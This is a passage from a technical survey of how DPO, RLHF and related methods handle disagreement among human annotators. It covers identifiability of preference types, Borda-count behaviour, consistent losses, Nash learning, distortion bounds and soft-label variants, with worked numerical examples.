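$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The second formula contains $\tau$ because both answers come from the same person and so share the same $m$. When the vote splits three to one for A, two random people disagree 37.5% of the time. People asked twice contradict themselves just as often if each of them chooses A 75% of the time, but never do if three-quarters of them always choose A and the rest always choose B. The option to abstain is simpler to analyse because $\alpha$ is the share of people who use it.

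Saravanan and colleagues use these quantities in a rule for handling a divided pair. If $\alpha$ is above a threshold, the rule is to query, which means asking for more information or abstaining. If $\alpha$ is low and $\tau$ is high, the rule is to personalise. If both are low, it is to denoise, which means treating the split as random error around a shared preference. The rule checks $\alpha$ first because it makes little sense to denoise or personalise preferences that many people don't have.

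### How many answers the rule needs

The researchers tested this rule on simulated votes, without real annotators or a trained reward model. They created 360 response pairs, 120 for each action, and set both thresholds at 0.15. The pairs to denoise had $\tau$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.02. The pairs to personalise had $\tau$ raised to 0.35, and the pairs to query had $\alpha$ raised to 0.35 instead. All three groups used the same 120 values of $\mu$, so their forced-choice labels looked alike. Each pair had 512 forced choices, plus between 2 and 64 repeats (one person answering twice) and the same number of answers with abstention allowed. The researchers ran the simulation 250 times.

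The results match the theory. With forced choices alone, the best available rule always gives the same action and is right a third of the time. Adding repeats or abstention alone lets the rule distinguish two of the three actions, so it is right at most two thirds of the time. Adding both lets it distinguish all three.

It still makes mistakes at these budgets. By the variance formula in the paper, 64 repeats leave a standard error of about 0.12 on $\tau$. The pairs to denoise lie only 0.13 below the threshold, so the estimates for roughly one in seven of them would fall above the threshold. To guarantee a 95% chance of the right action on every pair in this simulation, the paper's sample sizes are about 80,800 forced choices, 20,200 repeats and 1,260 answers with abstention per pair. Those are worst-case bounds, and far fewer would probably be enough, but MultiPref has only four annotations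 per pair.

A developer can estimate the average $\tau$ with far fewer labels per pair, because the formula for $\tau/2$ also holds when both disagreement rates are averages over many pairs. If, for each of 2,500 pairs, one person answers twice and another person answers once, the standard error on the average $\tau$ is at most about 0.03. The average would show how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent, but not which pairs it comes from.

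### Memory, habit and biased guesses

The formula for repeats assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same tendencies, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose everyone is equally likely to give either answer, so $\tau = 0$, but 30% of second answers simply copy the first. Then people contradict themselves 35% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula gives $\tau = 0.3$. That is twice the threshold in the simulation, so the rule would personalise to noise. A long gap between the questions reduces copying, but it also gives people time to change their minds, which makes stable differences look smaller than they are.

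*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether users like chatbots to draw on stored information about them, includes a small test of this kind. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 response pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% agreement when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so some of the remaining judgments may be ties rather than reversals.

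People evidently aren't very consistent, at least about weak preferences. But the study can't show how much of their disagreement is persistent. Each person judged responses to their own queries, so no two people saw the same pairs and there is no $D_{\text{diff}}$ to compare with.

In the same study, participants answered "about the same" in 148 of the 821 retained judgements (18%), even though the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences. Forcing participants to pick one option could have hidden these reactions.

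Another assumption is that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either response when forced to choose. They may instead favor the longer response or the one on the left. If nobody has a preference but three quarters pick the longer response when forced, the result is a three-to-one vote for a response that no one prefers. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the bias is unknown, forced choices don't even identify $\mu$. They assumed equal probabilities because that is the most favorable case for forced choices, so their negative result also holds under a more realistic assumption.

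The positive result for repeats is more fragile. If nobody has a preference, but half of people habitually break ties toward the longer response and half toward the shorter, everyone gives the same answer twice. Indifference then looks exactly like two groups with opposite preferences. Allowing people to abstain both times fixes this, because their repeated answers then identify $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ without any assumption about how people guess. The answers also show whether some people abstain more than others, and whether those people lean toward A or B when they do choose.

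### Opposite tastes cancel out

Reward models assume that a person's preferences on different pairs are connected. Someone who likes short answers to one prompt will probably like them elsewhere. With enough of this structure, one-off forced choices can reveal more about the source of disagreement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider a population made up of two types of people, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. They prove that the choice probabilities almost always determine both sets of scores and the size of each group. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the proof covers cases with at least five items and comparisons between every pair of them. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a randomly drawn set of scores has zero probability of being one.

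The exceptions include a case that matters here, in which the two types want opposite things. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a model with linear rewards. Each response has a list of known features, such as relevance and style, and each person has a list of weights $\beta$ on those features. The person's reward for a response is the weighted sum. Now suppose that half of people have weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. If the reward gap between two responses is $u$ for one half, it is $-u$ for the other, and the share of votes for the first response is

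$$\tfrac12\sigma(u) + \tfrac12\sigma(-u) = \tfrac12.$$

Every pair of responses gets an even vote whether the two halves of the voters have strongly opposed tastes or barely care, so the votes can't identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many voters.

Unequal groups have the same problem. If three quarters of people have weights $\beta$ and one quarter has $-\beta$, the vote on every pair is $\tfrac34\sigma(u) + \tfrac14\sigma(-u)$, which equals $\tfrac12\sigma(u) + \tfrac14$. A population in which half have weights $\beta$ and half answer at random produces exactly the same votes, so the votes can't distinguish a minority with opposite tastes from a larger group with no tastes.

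Exactly opposite tastes are a special case if there are only two types of annotator, but tastes probably vary continuously. A normal distribution of weights, for example, includes people near every taste and near its opposite, so the same cancellation lets many different distributions fit the votes equally well.

### A choice among three

Chidambaram and colleagues show that a small change to the question can solve this problem: let each person pick a favorite from three responses instead of two. Suppose one type assigns the responses rewards of $t$, $0$ and $-t$, and an equally large type assigns $-t$, $0$ and $t$. With three options, the Bradley-Terry formula generalises so that the probability of choosing a response is proportional to $e$ raised to its reward. Both types therefore choose the middle response with probability

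$$\frac{1}{e^{t} + 1 + e^{-t}}.$$

| Strength of tastes, t | Vote between any two of the responses | Share choosing the middle response out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 33% |
| 1 | 50/50 | 24% |
| 2 | 50/50 | 12% |
| 3 | 50/50 | 5% |

When annotators choose between two responses, the votes of the two camps cancel out. When they choose among three, the camps favor responses at opposite ends, so the stronger their tastes, the fewer people choose the middle response.

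A 12% share alone doesn't prove that there are two camps, because everyone might agree that the middle response is worse. If they did, it would lose about 79% of its two-way votes against either of the others, rather than half. The assumption of linear rewards rules out this explanation even without the two-way votes. If the middle response lies halfway between the other two on every feature, each person's reward for it must also lie halfway between their rewards for the other two, so it can't be lower than both.

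The general theorem comes from economics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved it for a standard model of how consumers choose between products. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, choices among three or more options determine the full distribution of weights under these conditions:

- The rewards are linear in known features, and people choose by the formula above.
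- The features of each response vary freely over some range around zero. The range can be small.
- Very extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of their powers don't grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The weights are independent of the features, so people with different tastes see the same mix of prompts and responses.

One choice from each person is enough, but the theorem assumes infinitely many people and doesn't give the number needed in practice. It also identifies only how common each taste is, not which taste a particular person has. Chidambaram and colleagues use such data in EM-DPO, an algorithm that groups annotators by type and trains a model for each group.

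Some developers have already collected suitable data but discarded the useful part. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking includes the annotator's favorite among any three of them. Splitting a ranking into separate anonymous pairs removes that information.

Another solution is to collect many two-way comparisons from each person and keep track of who made them. With enough varied comparisons, a developer can solve for one person's weights directly. This takes at least as many comparisons as features, so a reward model with 4,096 features would need at least 4,096 comparisons from every annotator.

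### How realistic the three-option conditions are

Chidambaram and colleagues say they assumed linear rewards mainly to make the analysis possible, and they list more general rewards as an open question. Linearity is plausible for features like relevance and style, but less so for features like length, because many people dislike both very short and very long answers. A linear model can't represent that preference, and with such a model, a shared preference for medium-length answers might look like a difference in taste.

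The choice formula also simplifies how people choose. Psychologists have found a compromise effect, in which people favor an option because it lies between two others. This effect would raise the share of the middle response and hide the two camps in the example above.

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that people with different tastes see the same prompts. It holds when a developer assigns prompts at random, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume, but not when users judge responses to their own questions, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* or on Chatbot Arena. Suppose programmers ask only about code and prefer short answers, while cooks ask only about food and prefer long ones. The votes would look the same if everyone wanted short answers about code and long answers about food. Adding more options per question cannot separate these explanations, because programmers still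 never judge answers about food.

### Taste, values and misreadings look alike

Even under ideal conditions, neither method finds the cause of a disagreement. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, a person's type can include their values, their tastes and how they interpret the task. They say that persistent disagreement may be a nuisance rather than a meaningful difference in values. The weights $\beta$ are just as ambiguous, since someone may put weight on confident explanations out of taste or because they can't check the content.

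The user who wanted to find a generator of a multiplicative group got the Sieve of Eratosthenes. An annotator who doesn't know number theory may approve of that answer today and again next week. This repeated approval adds to $\tau$ just as a stable taste for short answers would, but personalising for this annotator would mean giving them wrong answers. People who disagree about whether a model should list ways to physically discipline a pet will also give stable labels, but a high $\tau$ is no reason to give each side what it wants.

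A single cause can also affect any of the three quantities. When a prompt is ambiguous, an annotator who always reads it the same way adds to $\tau$, one who reads it differently each time adds noise, and one who notices the ambiguity and abstains adds to $\alpha$.

Annotators also abstain for different reasons. If two responses are equally good, the model can give either one without asking the user anything. If people can't compare them, a question might help. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single "no preference" button reveals only the total of these two reactions, while separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" reveal how common each is. But an annotator might press "can't compare" because the prompt is unclear, or because one response is more accurate and the other is kinder.

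## What DPO optimises when annotators want different things

DPO trains a policy on anonymous votes, even though these don't show why annotators disagree. When annotators have different reward functions, there is no single reward to maximise, and it isn't obvious what DPO does instead.

Suppose annotators fall into types, each with its own reward function, and every annotator chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. One possible goal for a model that serves all of them is to maximise the average of the types' rewards, weighted by the size of each type. Shirali and colleagues adopt this goal. DPO can fail to achieve it even with unlimited data.

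### Averaged votes don't follow Bradley-Terry

In a simple example, two equally large types of annotator compare three responses, A, B and C. The first type prefers A to B and B to C by three to one each, and therefore A to C by nine to one. The second type is indifferent and picks at random.

| Comparison | First type | Second type | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| B over C | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
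| A over C | 90% | 50% | 70% |

In the whole population, the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 5 to 3. Bradley-Terry multiplies them, which gives odds of 25 to 9 for A over C, or 73.5%. In the actual vote, 70% prefer A to C, so no three scores can reproduce this table, although each type of annotator follows the model exactly.

This happens because the logistic function is curved. Reward gaps add up in log-odds, but pooling annotators averages their probabilities. When the first type's reward gap doubles, its odds of choosing the response it prefers rise from 3:1 to 9:1, but the probability rises only from 75% to 90%. Shirali and colleagues prove the general point by comparing products of probabilities around a cycle. Under Bradley-Terry, the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A have the same product as the three reverse probabilities. Here the products are 0.117 and 0.098,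 so the pooled preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry.

### DPO ranks by Borda count

DPO therefore has to compromise between votes that it can't all match. To find the compromise, let $p(y \succ y')$ be the share of votes for $y$ over $y'$, let $q(y)$ be the probability of drawing $y$ when someone assembles the pairs, and let $\hat r(y)$ be the implied reward. Assume unlimited data, two independent draws for each pair, and a network that can give any response any score. At the minimum, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to each $\hat r(y)$ is zero, which means

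$$\sum_{y'} q(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) \;=\; \sum_{y'} q(y')\,p(y \succ y').$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$, the probability that a random annotator prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative. The left-hand side is the policy's prediction of that probability. DPO therefore matches every response's average win rate, even where it mispredicts individual pairs. Because the left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher implied reward.

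In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for reward models when all alternatives are equally likely, and Shirali and colleagues adapted it to DPO. The result applies to any "hidden context", which Siththaranjan and colleagues define as anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model. This includes differences between annotators and the instructions they received. If some annotators judge helpfulness and others harmlessness, a reward model trained on the mixture also combines the two goals by Borda count.

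The theorem determines the order of the implied rewards but not their size. Because the implied reward measures change from the reference model, the theorem also doesn't determine which response the policy produces most often.

### A summary length that few people want

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader and summaries of three lengths.

| Reward for a summary | Short | Medium | Long |
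|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly favor medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, so DPO ranks it first. Against short, medium gets 73.1% of the votes from readers who want long summaries, 4.7% from those who want short ones and 73.1% from the rest, for an average of 50.3%. By symmetry, it beats long by the same margin, while short and long tie.

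Readers who want short summaries prefer short to medium by 3 points, and the other two types each prefer medium to short by 1 point. The average preference therefore favors short. But a 3-point gap moves the expected vote only about twice as far from 50% as a 1-point gap does, so medium narrowly wins the vote.

Although this is narrow, it changes the policy a lot. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three lengths equal probability, DPO produces the medium summary 36% of the time, while the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty produces it 1.8% of the time. The developer could not detect this from the data, because a single set of scores fits these votes exactly.

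The same mechanism can override a minority with a lot at stake. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. That response wins 56% of the votes, although its average reward is lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

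In all these examples, a preference counts as stronger when a person expresses it more consistently, whatever they have at stake, because Bradley-Terry rewards are log-odds. This also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate, a problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues raise for Borda count generally. Suppose the readers who want long summaries always picked the long one, instead of picking it about 95% of the time against medium and 98% against short, but still voted honestly between medium and short. Long would then overtake medium.

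### The ranking depends on the alternatives

Unlike the average reward, the Borda count depends on $q$, the distribution of responses in the data. Developers can therefore change how DPO ranks two responses by changing how often a third one appears.

Suppose there are two equally common types, with these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
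| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 beats response 1 with 50.2% of the votes. Response 1 beats response 3 with 57.5%, while response 2 beats it with only 52.0%. If response 3 makes up 2% of the data and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks response 2 first, but if response 3 makes up 4%, DPO ranks response 1 first. Collecting more data with the same mix of responses won't change either ranking.

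Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They treated party leanings as types, estimated each type's rewards from its answers, and computed Borda counts with all options equally likely to appear as alternatives. They then searched for another distribution of alternatives that would change the ranking, and found one for 306 questions (20%). The top option changed for 136 questions. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough.

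For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda winner was "not too likely", the second or third choice of every political group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner.

The 20% figure relies on pairwise votes generated by a model, because respondents picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs. The search was also for the smallest distribution shift that would work, which may not resemble any shift that happens in practice. On most questions, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, probably because the parties answered similarly. The test shows that the problem can arise with realistic opinions, but not how often it arises in data for language models.

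### Anonymous votes can't reveal the average reward

A better loss function can't reliably rank responses by average reward if it uses the same anonymous votes. Suppose a quarter of annotators pick A over B 95% of the time, and the other three quarters pick A 35% of the time. The vote is exactly even. The reward gap between A and B is the log-odds of picking A, which is 2.94 for the first group and −0.62 for the second, so A's average reward is higher by 0.27. Swapping the names of A and B leaves the vote even but gives B the higher average reward. Any method that uses only the votes must treat these two populations alike, so it ranks the responses wrongly for at least one of them or declares a tie.

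Shirali and colleagues prove this impossibility for any continuous choice formula. They credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with an early version for annotators who choose without noise, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with extending it to Bradley-Terry. In one proof, Shirali and colleagues multiply everyone's rewards by 100, then add enough indifferent people that the original population is 1% of the total. This leaves the average reward unchanged but brings every vote within half a percentage point of even. Larger factors bring the votes arbitrarily close to even, so no fixed amount of data guarantees a better-than-chance ranking.

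The developer needs either more structure, such as the linear rewards and three-way choices discussed above, or some information about which annotator expressed which preference. Shirali and colleagues analyse what DPO can do with a little of this information and with a lot of it.

### Two labels from the same person

The smaller repair starts from the error that DPO makes. For a pair of responses, let $u$ be the reward gap of a random annotator and $\bar u$ its average over annotators. The true vote is the average of $\sigma(u)$, but DPO models it as $\sigma(\bar u)$. A Taylor expansion around $\bar u$ gives a better approximation:

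$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)] \approx \sigma(\bar u) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar u)\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

First-order corrected DPO puts the policy's implied reward gap $h$ in the place of $\bar u$ and uses the result as the predicted vote:

$$P = \sigma(h) + \frac{c}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V.$$

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under $P$. $V$ is an estimate of the variance, and $c$ sets the strength of the correction. Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary DPO, and the derivation suggests $c = 1$.

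Anonymous votes can't supply $V$, as Shirali and colleagues prove for most practical estimators, but two labels from each person can. The developer trains a second network to predict the probability that one person gives a particular pair of answers. If $J_{AA}$ is the predicted probability that someone asked twice picks A both times, and $J_{AB}$ that they pick A and then B, the vote for A is $J_{AA}+J_{AB}$ and

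$$V = \frac{J_{AA} - (J_{AA}+J_{AB})^2}{\sigma'(h)^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is $\tau/4$ in the notation of the previous section. Each person's two labels can be about different prompts. This makes the data easy to collect, but the network must then use answers to different questions to estimate how people would answer the same question twice.

In a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three types of annotator, ordinary DPO favored the middle position, while the optimal policy favored two positions, one on each side of it. The corrected loss favored these outer positions at $c = 1$, and more strongly at higher values of $c$.

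The correction works less well in the summary-length example. It always pulls the predicted vote toward 50%, so the policy needs a larger gap to match the same vote. At $c = 1$, medium's lead over short grows from 0.013 to 0.022, when it should be −0.33. The lead changes sign only when $c$ exceeds about 2.4. Part of the problem is that the formula underestimates the variance, giving 1.66 instead of 3.56, because the approximation assumes that people's rewards are fairly close together. Shirali and colleagues also report that values of $c$ above 1 work better, but a developer who doesn't know the true rewards has no obvious way to choose one.

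### Learning only from unanimous pairs

With more information, DPO can reach the average reward exactly. Suppose there are $K$ equally common types, and one annotator of each type labels every pair. The consistent loss drops every pair on which they disagree. On the remaining pairs it is

$$-\log \sigma(K h),$$

where $h$ is the implied reward of the unanimous winner minus that of the loser. A loss is consistent if unlimited data leads it to the optimal policy.

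To see why this works, let $u_k$ be type $k$'s reward gap between A and B. All types pick A with probability $\prod_k \sigma(u_k)$ and B with probability $\prod_k \sigma(-u_k)$. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$, the odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are

$$\prod_k e^{u_k} = e^{u_1 + \dots + u_K} = e^{K\bar u}.$$

Among unanimous pairs, then, the log-odds are $K$ times the average reward gap. In the summary-length example, all three readers prefer short to medium 6.9% of the time and medium to short 2.5% of the time. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous votes, although it narrowly loses the overall vote. However, the loss discards more than 90% of the comparisons between these two lengths.

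It would be natural to look for a loss that also learns from the divided pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that there isn't one, under these conditions:

- There are at least four types, all equally common, and each labels every pair once.
- Annotators choose by Bradley-Terry.
- The loss depends on the prompt and responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

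Any consistent loss must then have zero gradient on every divided pair, because its minimum has to lie at the average reward gap for every possible combination of preferences. Suppose all types but two are almost certain of their answers, with at least one of these nearly certain types on each side. In practice, only four patterns of votes can then occur, and all four are divided. As the preferences of the two uncertain types vary, the minimum can stay at the average reward gap only if none of the four patterns affects the policy. This argument needs at least four types, so it leaves open whether a better loss exists for two or three.

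It also applies only to losses that train the policy directly. A developer who knows the types can train a separate reward model for each, average their scores, relabel the pairs with the average and then run DPO. This uses every label, including those on divided pairs, because each reward model only has to fit the choices of one type. However, it requires training and storing a model for every type.

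### The test on Llama-3-8B

Shirali and colleagues tested the consistent loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot responses. They replaced the human labels with labels from three simulated types of annotator: one preferred long text, one short and one mid-length. The table shows how often the trained models ranked two test responses in the same order as the true average reward, averaged over five runs.

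| | Ordinary loss, anonymous labels | Consistent loss, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The consistent loss did better in every run, though for policies the gain ranged from 1 to almost 9 percentage points.

However, the experiment avoids the method's main drawback, which is having to discard pairs when annotators disagree. When the simulated annotators disagreed about a pair, the researchers resampled their votes until all three agreed. Real annotators would not answer the same question afresh ten times. For medium against short summaries, reaching agreement would take about 32 votes on average, while the ordinary loss got one vote per pair. The results show that the loss works when unanimous labels are plentiful, but not that it beats ordinary DPO on the same number of votes, or with people whose tastes involve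 more than length.

### Majorities that go in a circle

So far the votes have at least put the responses in some order. They don't have to. Suppose three annotators rank three responses like this:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can match these majorities, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. DPO's best fit gives A, B and C the same implied reward and so predicts an even vote on every pair, although each real vote is two to one.

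Wills and colleagues measure how much such patterns raise DPO's loss. For any three responses A, B and C, they add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which sum to zero under Bradley-Terry. They square this sum, average it over randomly drawn triples, and call the result the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$. With a large enough network, DPO can get within $\mathcal{I}/24$ of the lowest loss that any predictor of the votes could reach. If all actual and predicted vote shares lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, it can't get closer than $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$, however large the network is.

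For the circle above, with all responses equally common, $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.96. The unavoidable extra loss must therefore lie between 0.018 and 0.040, and it is actually 0.038. In the example with one indifferent type, where the votes violate Bradley-Terry but don't form a circle, the upper bound is only 0.0003. Dong and colleagues (2026), whose work Wills and colleagues cite, likewise attribute part of the excess loss to majority cycles.

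But a policy can have a low loss and still serve people badly. In the summary-length example, the triangle-curl is zero, so DPO predicts the votes perfectly, yet it ranks the worst length first. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from data to future work, so it isn't clear how much loss it adds for real annotators.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One way to handle majority cycles is to stop assigning each response a score. A general preference model instead takes two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other, so it can represent a cycle. But a developer can't simply maximise its output, because whether a response is good depends on which response it is compared with.

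Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, solves this by making two policies compete:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y \succ y')\big],$$

with both policies kept close to the reference model. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time against any permitted opponent. For the three annotators above, without the KL restraint, it produces A, B and C a third of the time each, like a good player of rock-paper-scissors.

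This also removes the dependence on how often each alternative appears, as long as the data covers every pair. In the example with rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for the first type, response 2 beats both others, so Nash learning favors it no matter how common response 3 is.

Nash learning doesn't preserve minority preferences, however. If three quarters of annotators prefer A to B, the unregularised solution always produces A. Nash learning also selects the medium summary, because annotators prefer it to each of the other two by 50.3% to 49.7%.

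It is also harder to carry out. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, classify it as a method that optimises win rate directly. They prove that, unlike with such methods, a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. In their experiments, however, the direct methods did worse than the theory would suggest because they were hard to optimise, and optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

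### How much average utility each method can lose

Since no method can always find the response with the highest average reward, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a method can fall short. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $b$ sets how reliably people choose the response they like better. (The paper calls $b$ β, but this is not DPO's β.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method finds.

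If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(b) = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

Suppose people choose their favorite over their least favorite 99% of the time, so that $b$ is about 4.60 and $D(b)$ about 2.34. To see where the loss comes from, imagine that 19% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all others, while the remaining 81% have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the others. Every pairwise vote is then almost exactly even. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the votes can't be used to tell which one it is. If the majority's preference is made even weaker and the group sizes are adjusted to keep the votes even, the ratio between these averages rises to 2.34.

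Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. Its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. It can still have lower average utility than that policy because the logistic function is curved, but the curve stays between straight lines, which limits the ratio of the two utilities. The largest possible ratio is the curve's steepest slope, 1/4, divided by its average slope between 0 and $b$, which equals $D(b)$.

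DPO and RLHF, which are equivalent in this analysis, have weaker guarantees:

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D(b)$ | $D(b)$ |
| DPO and RLHF | Between roughly $b$ (for large $b$) and $D(b)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $b$ |

The exponential case requires a response that is common in the comparisons but very rare under the reference model. The other responses' scores then mostly reflect how they do against that response, and can rank them badly. The KL limit prevents the policy from producing the common response, so it chooses among the others using the bad ranking. If the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws, the distortion of DPO and RLHF has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits its leaderboard the same way as a reward model, and that it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more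 often.

These are worst cases for a single prompt and unlimited data, so they don't show that Nash learning does better on a typical population. In the summary-length example, both methods favor the medium summary, with a distortion of 1.33 if there is no KL limit. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how bad DPO can get when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, which is a common way to collect pairs.

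A policy can meet a guarantee about the population's average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, by training a policy that responds differently depending on the user's groups. The paper tests this method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure utility. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method still needs only one comparison from each person, but the developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, during both training and use.

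## Keeping vote shares, ties and annotator reliability in the pairwise loss

A developer can use more of the annotators' answers and still train with a pairwise loss. The developer keeps the pair and the logistic function and changes only the label, the possible outcomes, the margin, the scale or the weight of each vote. Each change assumes something about why annotators disagree, and most assume that everyone shares one underlying preference.

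### Changing the label

Let $u$ be the implied reward gap in favor of the response marked as better. Several methods use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -s\,\log\sigma(u) - (1-s)\,\log\sigma(-u),$$

where the label $s$ lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary DPO sets $s = 1$. For any label strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(u) = s$, so the label sets a target gap of $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$.

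The oldest variant is label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023. It sets $s = 1-\varepsilon$ for every pair, which assumes that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.20. Smoothing stops the gap from growing without limit, but if a majority vote has already reduced each pair to one label, unanimous and divided pairs get the same target.

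Noise-corrected DPO, which *RE-PO* credits to Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), makes the same assumption but moves the target the other way. If random errors reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the votes look more divided than people really are. With $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random label errors, the corrected loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The developer has to know the error rate $\varepsilon$ in advance, and its value matters a lot. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/4, the correction treats a three-to-one vote as a unanimous vote with errors, and no finite reward gap between the two responses minimises the loss.

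A soft label sets $s$ to the vote share. For a single pair, this gives the same loss as keeping every vote as its own row. The table compares the target gaps for a pair with four votes.

| Method | 4 to 0 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label, smoothing of 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20, in whichever direction the tie-break picks |
| All votes, smoothing of 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Soft label | No limit | 1.10 | 0 |
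| All votes, noise correction with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | No limit | 1.47 | 0 |

A soft label of 1/2 gives a gap of zero whether the annotators waver, don't care or belong to two opposed camps.

### Fuzzy labels

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes the label from graded judgements on several criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, instead of using the raw vote share. It turns each judgement into a "fuzzy number", a triple of low, central and high values. "A is clearly better" becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.0), "A is slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), and a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). It then combines the annotators' triples within each criterion, gives more weight to criteria on which annotators agree, and averages the final triple to get the label $s$.

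The step that combines annotators favors the majority, although Pan and colleagues say their method balances majority and minority views. It first finds a robust consensus, in which an annotator far from the others can get zero weight. It then ranks the annotators by closeness to that consensus and gives most of the weight to the middle of the ranking. Suppose three annotators say that A is clearly better and the fourth says that B is clearly better. With the published settings, the fourth gets 7% of the weight instead of 25%. This raises the label from 0.70, the plain average of the four central values, to 0.83 and nearly doubles the target gap, from 0.85 to 1.60.

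The evaluation is unusual in this literature because it uses annotators' labels and not a judge's win rates. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested it on 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement from each of the two. These are the results on MultiPref:

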